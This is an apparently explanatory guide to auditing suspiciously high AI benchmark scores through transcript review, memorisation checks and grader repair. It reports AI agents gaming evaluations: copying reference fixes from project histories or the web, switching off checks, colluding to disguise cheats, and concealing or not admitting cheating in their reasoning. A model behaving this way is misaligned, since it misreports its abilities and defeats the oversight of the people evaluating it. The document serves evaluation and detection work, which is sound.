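*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends sampling suspiciously short successes and cases where a model solved harder tasks but failed easier ones. A score of 1.0 includes no failures, so the second check needs results from an easier test or from the system's other runs.

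In CORE-Bench, agents reproduce the results of published research. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final chart. The transcript shows that GPT-5.4 answered correctly by reading the labels in the code that draws the chart, without running the programs.

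When an agent is paying attention to the scoring, its reasoning often shows it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists it as a warning sign when an agent keeps or changes code because of how it expects the grader to behave, rather than because of what it learned from debugging. Redwood Research describes agents that read the paper about their benchmark, wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail solutions that obviously cheated, and worked together to make their cheats look legitimate.

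A close match with the reference solution is another reason to read the transcript. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran describes how the software company Superconductor noticed that one agent's code looked suspiciously like the original programmers' work. The transcript showed that the agent had found the original change and copied it.

### Which shortcuts are legitimate

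Reviewers should decide what counts as legitimate before they read how any task was passed. Otherwise they may excuse a shortcut by a system they like and condemn the same shortcut by another. They can ask whether the shortcut would also work on a new task of the same kind. For example, a programmer with a new bug can read the documentation, but can't look up someone else's fix because none exists yet.

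By this standard, a lot of internet use is fair. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents mostly went online to install software. On hacking puzzles, they read documentation and used a public database of factorised numbers, which CAISI considers legitimate. Finding a published walkthrough of the same puzzle is not legitimate, because it shows only that the agent can search.

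Tool use alone is therefore weak evidence. In Superconductor's audit, all 339 runs used Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, but only 49 retrieved the original solution. Of those, 32 reused it directly and 17 studied it and relied on it.

Whether a source is proper also depends on the purpose of the test. Jain accepts that a codebase's history may be a proper source if the test measures how well an agent works with a real codebase. Mohl and colleagues found that some SWE-bench Verified task descriptions already contain the complete fix. An agent that follows such a description has done nothing wrong, but its pass is weak evidence of skill.

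Passes that rely on memory are harder to judge. In one run on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on software with known flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 apparently remembered a secret key built into a public program and used it to pass. A human reviewer and two model reviewers were unsure whether this was a violation. A human expert might also remember the key, so the pass seems fair if the test measures whether an agent can attack that program, but it is unearned if the test measures the ability to discover a weakness.

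Written rules can be too loose or too strict. CAISI's instructions for Cybench did not tell agents to avoid walkthroughs. Its instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although security researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. CAISI has since corrected both. An agent that broke no stated rule shouldn't be called a cheat, but its pass may still be useless as a measurement.

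### How to review the transcripts

Reviewers should read a random sample of the passes and every outlier. The sample lets them estimate how common unearned passes are, and the outliers are more likely to reveal new kinds. To cover more transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some in full and, for others, only the start and end or a few turns around a suspicious step.

If reviewers find no unearned passes in n randomly chosen transcripts, their true rate is probably below about 3/(nc), by the same rule of three used for a lenient grader, where c is the share of such passes that reviewers would notice.

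Mohl and colleagues' sample sizes fit this formula. To rule out a rate above 5%, people who notice 80% of cases need to read about 75 transcripts. A model that detects only 50% of cases must be run on about 120.

A model can search the transcripts that nobody has time to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system with three reviewer models. Each receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known types of cheating, with examples of what does and does not count. Each reviewer names any cheating it finds, cites the relevant messages and gives its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Early reviewers flagged too much, and some flagged every internet search, so CAISI narrowed the instructions after people checked the results.

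People still need to confirm what the models flag. Mohl and colleagues tested how well two models find runs in which the agent had access to the answer. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of these runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%. Counting a flag from either model raised the share caught to only 75%. The published figures imply that only about 40% of GPT-5.4's flags were right. On CVE-Bench, the two models flagged almost every run, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task.

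Luo and colleagues have one model judge each pass and a second challenge the verdict. If the first calls the pass legitimate, the second tries to show that it was a violation. If the first calls it unearned, the second tests the evidence. Another model settles disagreements. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 transcripts themselves. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them, but kappa was only 0.25, and whenever they disagreed, the same one was harsher. On the 31 transcripts where they agreed on the exact category, the models' verdict always matched theirs, which is encouraging, although those were the clear cases.

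### What the audits found

CAISI searched its old evaluation records in 2025, and people confirmed each successful case. The percentages in the table are shares of all runs, including failures, so they would be higher as shares of passing runs only.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
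| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% | o3 twice |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% | o4-mini on five tasks |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Got the required effect without using the specified flaw | 4.8% | Several |

In one of the o4-mini cases, a check in the program failed when it shouldn't have. The model was supposed to correct the underlying problem, but it switched off the check.

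CAISI presents these rates as lower bounds. They are averages over models that behaved very differently. The five o4-mini cases are 0.2% of all SWE-bench runs but 1% of o4-mini's runs, so a reader checking one system's score needs that system's rate. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess an answer, and CAISI found that this never worked.

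DebugML's 2026 audit, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, covered nine benchmarks. Rajendhran reports that it found thousands of cases of cheating in at least 28 submissions. The audit separates cheating by developers, who build answers or hints into the software around the model, from cheating by agents, which look for the answer themselves, for example in a project's history. Some of the Terminal-Bench submissions described earlier are examples of cheating by developers.

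If the developer supplied the answers, every result from that software is suspect, even for tasks where the transcript looks normal, but if the agent found them, reviewers can judge each run separately. Reviewers can't infer a rate from a count of cases alone, because a few dozen submissions can contain many thousands of runs.

In Cursor's 2026 audit, a model examined 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. It saw the task and the whole transcript but not whether the run had passed. Jain reports that in 57% of all runs the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the project's history. In 63% of successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model, and Cursor sells a competing model, but scores dropped after Cursor blocked access to the fixes,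 which supports the main finding.

If the audited runs passed at the published rate of 87.1%, about 637 passed, and about 400 of those had copied the fix. Blocking access lowered the score by 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks, so the model could probably have solved around three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself. This estimate is rough because scores also vary by chance from run to run.

Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passes on five benchmarks. For SWE-bench Pro, they compared models on tasks that all of those models had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt was a violation.

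| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

Most of the recent fall came from agents taking fewer answers from project histories. The newest models may be less prone to this, but Luo and colleagues did not equalise access to the internet or to those histories, so a change in the set-up could also explain the fall. The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, violations affected only 1.5% of Claude Fable 5's tasks and 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A low rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model's score on another is free of violations.

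### What reviewers can miss

Model reviewers do best when the task is simple and the cheating is obvious. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 judged solutions to programming-contest problems. On the unambiguous problems, it caught every known case of cheating and wrongly flagged one solution. Larger projects are harder to review because there are more legitimate reasons to open a file or change a test.

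The transcript may also lack the evidence needed to identify an exploit. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the transcript and the result, but no records from the grader. The model missed 65% of the real exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than random guessing. A transcript shows what the agent tried, but reviewers may need the grader's code and records to tell whether the attempt affected the score.

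An agent's stated reasoning doesn't reliably show what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Reviewers should check the agent's actions, such as which files it opened and which pages it fetched, and treat its explanations as extra evidence.

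Some patterns appear only across many runs. A short answer looks normal until you see it repeated across 30 different tasks. In CAISI's CVE-Bench results, several models found the same way around particular tasks, which pointed to flaws in those tasks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether comparing transcripts helps, using 517 artificial ones. GPT-5.2 still made many mistakes when it saw transcripts in groups, but it scored 63%, compared with 45% when it saw them one at a time, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

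Two careful reviews can also disagree because they apply different rules. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred set-up, and CAISI learned of the difference only by reading transcripts that the others had published.

### Publish the score with and without the disputed passes

Reasonable reviewers can disagree, so the published result should show how much it depends on their decisions. METR (2026) did this when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it had detected cheating.

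| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

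Leaving out disputed passes can never lower a score of 1.0. If reviewers dispute 15 of 100 passes and drop them, the system has passed 85 out of 85 tasks and still scores 1.0. Counting the disputed passes as failures gives 0.85. The developer should publish that figure beside the original score, along with the number of disputed passes and the rule the reviewers used to identify them.

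## Try new questions on the same skill

A tester can run the system on new tasks that need the same skill and compare the result with its benchmark score. An agent that has learned to handle refunds should do about as well on a new refund as on those in the benchmark, while one that has memorised the benchmark's answers should do worse. The difference measures how much memorisation raised the score, which recall probes like OpenAI's do not measure.

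Answers still leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for test examples in the output of four recent base models (models not yet trained as assistants). Depending on the model, it found 7.7% to 12.5% of the examples in DROP, a reading test, by its loosest criterion and 1.9% to 3.3% by its strictest. Such a search can miss leaked examples, so comparing scores on the original and new questions is useful even when the search finds none.

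### How large a drop to expect

Suppose a system has memorised the answers to a share c of the old tasks, and can solve a share p of all tasks without relying on memory. Its score on the old tasks is c + (1 − c)p and its score on the new ones is p, so

drop = c(1 − p).

If c = 0.5, the score drops by 20 percentage points for a system with p = 0.6, but by only 2.5 points for a system with p = 0.95, because the stronger system could have solved nearly all of the memorised tasks anyway. A small drop therefore shows that memorisation barely raised the score, but the system may still have seen the answers.

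Even a perfect score earned without memorisation will usually fall a little on new questions. A system that passes 99% of tasks can pass 200 out of 200 by luck, but on average it will fail two of the next 200. A fall from 1.0 to 0.99 is therefore no evidence of memorisation.

### Newly written tasks

The most direct approach is to write new tasks that match the old ones. The main difficulty is making them equally hard, because harder tasks would also lower a system's score.

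Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write new problems, without help from language models, that needed the same number of steps as the old ones. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The researchers also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. They named the remaining 1,205 problems GSM1k.

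They checked the match in three ways:

- People tried to pick out one new problem from a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- People working against the clock solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes.
- Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, could not have memorised it. They did about equally well on both sets.

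The largest drop on the new problems was 8%, and nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to drop more, which is further evidence of memorisation. But the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

The researchers think this was because the strongest models could solve the problems anyway, not because their training data were cleaner. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above predicts the same pattern. Even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had real ability, although memorisation had inflated its original score.

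A harder successor to a benchmark can't serve as a matched set of new questions. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul cites a fall from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro as a sign that scores do not carry over to new kinds of task. That fall is poor evidence of memorisation, because SWE-bench Pro is harder by design and OpenAI's audit implies that correct work alone could earn only about 76% on it.

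Matched tasks can also miss contamination from close paraphrases of the test in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined the training data of the open model Olmo 3. According to *Soft contamination*, a web summary of the study, the data contained equivalents of 76% of the CodeForces test problems and all of those in MBPP, another programming benchmark. Training on such equivalents raised scores on other problems from the same benchmark that the model had never seen. The gain was up to 22 points in controlled experiments and 13 to 19 points with a more realistic mix of training data, but it did not usually extend to related benchmarks. A tester who suspects this kind of training should therefore add tasks on the same skill from a different source.

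### Old tasks with the details changed

A tester can change the names, numbers or wording of the old tasks and recalculate the answers instead of writing new tasks. The tester can then compare each changed task with its original, which makes it easier to keep the difficulty equal. But even small changes can make a task harder or alter its correct answer.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. The researchers suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot truly reason.

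Later work weakened that conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight. Those four models may have been worse at arithmetic with large numbers rather than dependent on remembered answers. All 20 were fairly small open models, so the study doesn't cover the strongest systems.

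Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant detail to each problem, which cut GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems were not public, so the study used new ones, and at first it found a similar drop. But many of the added details could reasonably affect the answer. In one problem about a basketball score, the added detail was that officials had later reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. After the study removed such cases, the drop was only 0 to 2 points and could have been due to chance. The filter kept only 117 of 945 problems. A second model applying the same filter kept about three times as many, but the result was similar.

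Scores can drop after a change for reasons other than memorisation. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) changed the same 100 problems in seven ways. The stronger of the four models coped well with new wording and formatting, but all four did much worse when the prompt included conflicting instructions. Handling conflicting instructions is a different skill, so that change doesn't belong in a check for memorised answers.

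In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Software tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still contained the original bug, and people checked 100 examples of each kind of change.

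| Model | Original tasks | All four changes | Drop (points) | Drop from renaming alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | Not tested |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop is not comparable with the others. Rewording the bug reports made almost no difference, while renaming had the largest effect of any single change. The models therefore seem to have relied on familiar names in the code more than on familiar descriptions.

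But unfamiliar names can make code harder for anyone to follow. To check for this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them either way. This is weak evidence that the changes did not make the tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on the older tasks, and the same loss here would have been only four or five passes, which could happen by chance.

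The number of steps the agent took is more convincing. It rose by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones, so the agent had clearly benefited from being familiar with the old projects. Such familiarity is not the same as a memorised fix, and it would help a programmer who works on Django every day. But the original score overstates how well the agent can repair unfamiliar software.

Comparing models with each other can hide inflated scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tested 47 models on original, reworded and newly generated questions, and found that contamination raised most models' scores by similar amounts. A system's leaderboard rank can therefore be accurate even if its score of 1.0 is too high.

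### Tasks newer than the system

A system cannot have memorised a task that did not exist when its training ended. Testers can collect recent bugs or exam questions, check that each is newer than the system's last training data, and compare the system's score on them with its score on older tasks. If the system has internet access, they must also make sure it can't look up the answers.

The weakness of this design is that tasks change over time. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Engineers chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for their clear descriptions, so the newer tasks may be harder. They may also involve software features that were absent from the model's training data.

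Testers can separate these causes by running several models whose training ended at different times. If each model's score falls on tasks dated after its training ended, memorisation is a likely cause. If all the scores fall starting at the same task date, the tasks probably became harder.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models' memory on older and newer tasks. They gave each model a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 59% of a mostly newer set from the same projects, and 55% of tasks from other popular Python projects.

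Some bug reports mention the file, so the researchers also looked at only the reports that did not. For these, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% on mostly newer tasks from the same projects and 47% on tasks from other projects. The 20-point gap within the same projects suggests that o3 remembered particular tasks, though clearer bug reports in SWE-bench Verified could explain some of it. The study used models from 2024 and 2025. Naming a file is only the first step in fixing a bug, so the gap doesn't show how much the models' benchmark scores were inflated.

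A more recent comparison found signs of memorisation in stronger models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid an answer option in multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess it. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This does not mean they would score lower on new questions. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI is "pretty sure" that models that do well on GPQA Diamond can also answer similar questions, though this is his opinion and not a test result.

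### Whether a benchmark needs checking for each system

The same score can mean different things for systems trained differently, so Schmon argues that a benchmark must be validated for each system before its score can support a claim about that system's ability. He proposes that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" stating the assumptions behind the benchmark about the systems being tested.

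GSM8K is one of his examples, and the GSM1k results support his main point. On the new problems, some models dropped by up to 8% and others hardly changed, so a GSM8K score didn't mean the same thing for every model. A score of 80% would have overstated a Phi model's ability on new problems, but not a Claude model's.

His view that saturation is evidence about a benchmark's validity is harder to apply here. The best models scored above 95% on GSM8K but showed few signs of memorisation, and the clearest signs were in weaker models. A score near the maximum was a good reason to check the benchmark, but it was not enough to predict the result. The check also covered only school arithmetic, so it did not validate GSM8K as a test of reasoning in general.

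One matched set of new questions can validate a benchmark for many systems, which makes the check more practical than it may sound. The set has to stay private because it is no longer new once developers can train on it, although Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that secrecy prevents saturation. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, so it may no longer be new to current models.

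Few benchmarks come with this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers discussed validity.

### Fresh tasks in the invented example

In the invented example, a tester writes 60 new customer-service tasks with the same mix of requests as the original 200. The agent attempts each one once, under the same conditions as before. The people who regraded the original passes then grade the new answers by the same standard and accept 47 of the 60.

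| Tasks | Benchmark's grader | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 of 200 (100%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Fresh | Not used | 47 of 60 (78%) |

The 95% interval for the fresh tasks is about 66% to 87%, which includes the 82% that the reviewers accepted on the original tasks, so the comparison gives no sign of memorisation. Memorisation also cannot explain the large gap between the grader and the reviewers on the original tasks, because both judged the same answers. A lenient grader can explain that gap.

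The test is too small to rule out memorisation. The 95% interval for the change from 82% to 78% runs from a drop of about 19 points to a rise of about 11. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 490 answers of each kind, more than the original benchmark contains.

If the tester had used the benchmark's own grader on the fresh tasks, the result would have been misleading. From the earlier equation, s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, a change in the true success rate changes the score by

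change in score = (1 − a − b) × change in true success rate,

provided that the grader's error rates are the same on both sets. Suppose the agent really had memorised many answers, and its true success rate fell from 82% on the original tasks to 50% on the fresh ones. A grader that accepts 90% of wrong work and never rejects correct work would show a drop of only 3.2 points instead of 32. A grader that accepts all wrong work would show no drop.

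The grader in the example accepted every mistake the agent made on the original tasks, so it would probably have passed all 60 new answers. The developer could then have reported a perfect score on tasks the agent had never seen, even though 13 of the 60 answers were wrong.

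## Repair the grader and score again

Once testers know what is wrong with a grader or a task, they can fix it and run the probes again to check the repair. They then regrade the system's work to find out what it would have scored without the fault.

### Regrade or rerun

The kind of fault determines whether the tester has to run the system again. If only the grader was wrong, the tester can run the new grader on the saved outputs, which takes little effort and leaves the system's work unchanged. If the fault was in the task description, the tools or the environment, the system has to attempt the corrected task, because it produced its saved output for a different one. If nobody can repair a task, the tester removes it for every system.

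In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two faulty problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grader for one problem was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers and credited GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected version. The 10% cut-off saved money, but any weaker model that could have solved the corrected problem missed out on about two percentage points.

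A repair can introduce new faults, so the tester should rerun all the probes, including the harmless variants that a stricter check might reject. The tester should also try the new grader on wrong answers that weren't used to design it, since it may catch only the mistakes that prompted the repair.

In the invented example, the null agent passed 46 tasks by doing nothing, and reviewers rejected nine of the 50 passes they checked. The tester changes the grader to check what the agent told the customer and to compare the records more strictly. The null agent now scores zero, and every reference solution still passes. The transcripts contain the agent's replies and the final records, so the tester can regrade the original runs. With the repaired grader, the agent passes 166 of 200 tasks, or 83%, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 88%.

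That is close to the reviewers' 82%, but similar averages don't prove that the answers the new grader rejects are the incorrect ones. The tester should compare its verdicts with the reviewers' on the same 50 passes, and have people check some of the 34 new failures. The standard correction for grader errors, which was useless at a score of 1.0, works again. If the repaired grader still accepts 20% of the agent's wrong work and never rejects correct work, the true success rate is (0.83 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 79%.

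### Repairs that lowered scores

When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on flawed web applications, they found two faults in the grader. One was that, for one type of database attack, the grader searched a log for a sign that could appear even if the attack had failed. This overstated success by 32.5 percentage points.

Another attack required agents to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this part so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could contact the server directly, without attacking the application, and the grader counted that as success. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points. These two effects shouldn't be added, since Zhu and colleagues put the overall reduction at 33 points.

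Some faults are harder to remove. After BenchJack found ways to pass ten benchmarks without doing the tasks, Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs blocked almost all of the original exploits. But BenchJack found new exploits in the repaired benchmarks, and only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among the benchmarks that remained highly exploitable.

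The four that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, their share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

The benchmarks that stayed secure kept the agent well separated from the grader, scored by fixed rules, and read the agent's output in a strict format. If the agent and grader run in the same process, adding code can't fully separate them. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design choices to be undone". Even the zeros mean only that BenchJack found no further exploit.

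### Repairs that raised scores

Repairs can also raise scores. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that used automated checks and a model judge and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Some instructions were too specific, some tests checked too little, and some environments had changed because they relied on outside software. The makers published the repaired tasks as version 2.1, and the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, or about 11 tasks.

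The agents' ranking hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, which for 19 agents means a typical move of one or two places. A faulty benchmark can therefore rank systems fairly well while giving each one the wrong score. The rise was a net effect, because repairing the task with the missing answer, described earlier, lowered that task's pass rate.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, had a larger correction in late 2025. According to Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected answers such as 96.12 when the key contained more decimal places, that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95% after the repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, so the grader's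 errors account for only part of the gain.

People usually find faults like these by looking at failures, but the faults in CVE-Bench were found because agents passed too easily. Developers have more reason to investigate tasks their system failed than tasks it passed, so if a benchmark's makers repair only the faults that developers complain about, its scores will drift upwards. Testers should therefore examine passes as carefully as failures, especially at 1.0, where every result is a pass.

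### Cheap searches for more faults

A language model can search for faults that nobody has reported. BenchGuard, released in April 2026, gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings and asks it to find inconsistencies between them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, while the grader checked for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed. The mismatch was one of 12 defects that BenchGuard found in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's makers confirmed all 12.

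The researchers measured the hit rate on 50 biology tasks from another benchmark, BIXBench. Experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, correcting 24 problems. The table shows how many of the 24 each model identified exactly.

| Model used as auditor | Problems found, out of 24 | Cost for all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | $1.92 |
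| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 (83%) | $14.38 |

The models also found problems that the experts had missed. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, and all five models flagged this. But the models produced 383 findings in total, including duplicates, and many were minor or debatable. People took less than an hour to sort the findings that did not match the experts' corrections, and narrowed them down to five likely new problems. That is little time for an audit, though Tu and colleagues stress that experts still need to review the results.

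Another method is to look for questions that an unusually large number of models get wrong, then have a language model assess them. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* applied this method to nine benchmarks and reports that 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. The method works well for finding wrong answer keys, but it is much less useful for checking a suspicious 1.0, because a question that every model passes will not stand out.

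### What to publish with a corrected score

The developer should publish the old and new scores together, with the benchmark version for each, a list of every changed or removed task, and the probe results from before and after the repair. *Every Benchmark is Broken* recommends detailed version control for benchmarks, which lets readers see exactly which test produced a score. If the developer regrades only its own system, the new score isn't comparable with competitors' old scores.

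Some faults will remain, especially with model judges and software tests. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to describe these faults and estimate their effect, using a sample if necessary. For eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed, the makers did not acknowledge the weaknesses.

The audit's code should also be public. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue that an audit's conclusions can result from details of its implementation, with no sign of this in the published numbers. They studied audits that change a benchmark's questions and check whether the scores change, but mistakes in a repaired grader can go unnoticed in the same way.

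Readers may eventually need to do less of this work themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

### A near-perfect score that held up

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems, often after several weeks of research on each. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

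Epoch AI had repaired the benchmark before Astra took it. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores once people had finished checking.

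Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released in June, lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems out of the original 50. If the grader had rejected correct answers to all 19, a model that solved the problems honestly could have scored at most 62% on the old version. A score of 97.6% would then have been a sign that the model had seen the answers, but it is plausible on the repaired version.

The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 private ones, and 97.6% is consistent with solving 40 of them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions, so leaked answers are the most obvious concern. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, before the revision, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Even if all seven removed problems came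 from those 20, 13 would remain. If Epoch AI still withholds those 13 and Astra failed only one problem, Astra solved at least 12 of them.

Earlier results also suggest that access did not help much. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, though the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the revised version, and Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's part of the set.

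There is also some evidence about how Astra found its answers. It solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own. At least one model has now solved each problem, so none appears to be impossible.

The grader checks only the final answer, so a model can pass without proving its method is valid. With 40 successes out of 41, the 95% interval for the success rate on similar problems runs from about 87% to nearly 100%. But the private problems, the repairs before the test and the strong result from a rival's model make the score much more credible than an unexplained 1.0. Epoch AI considers Tier 4 saturated.

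### What to do with a benchmark at its ceiling

If the grader is sound, a saturated benchmark can still serve as a check against regressions, as Anthropic recommends. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails about two tasks in 200. If an update cuts its success rate to 95%, the agent will fail about ten, and the developer will probably notice.

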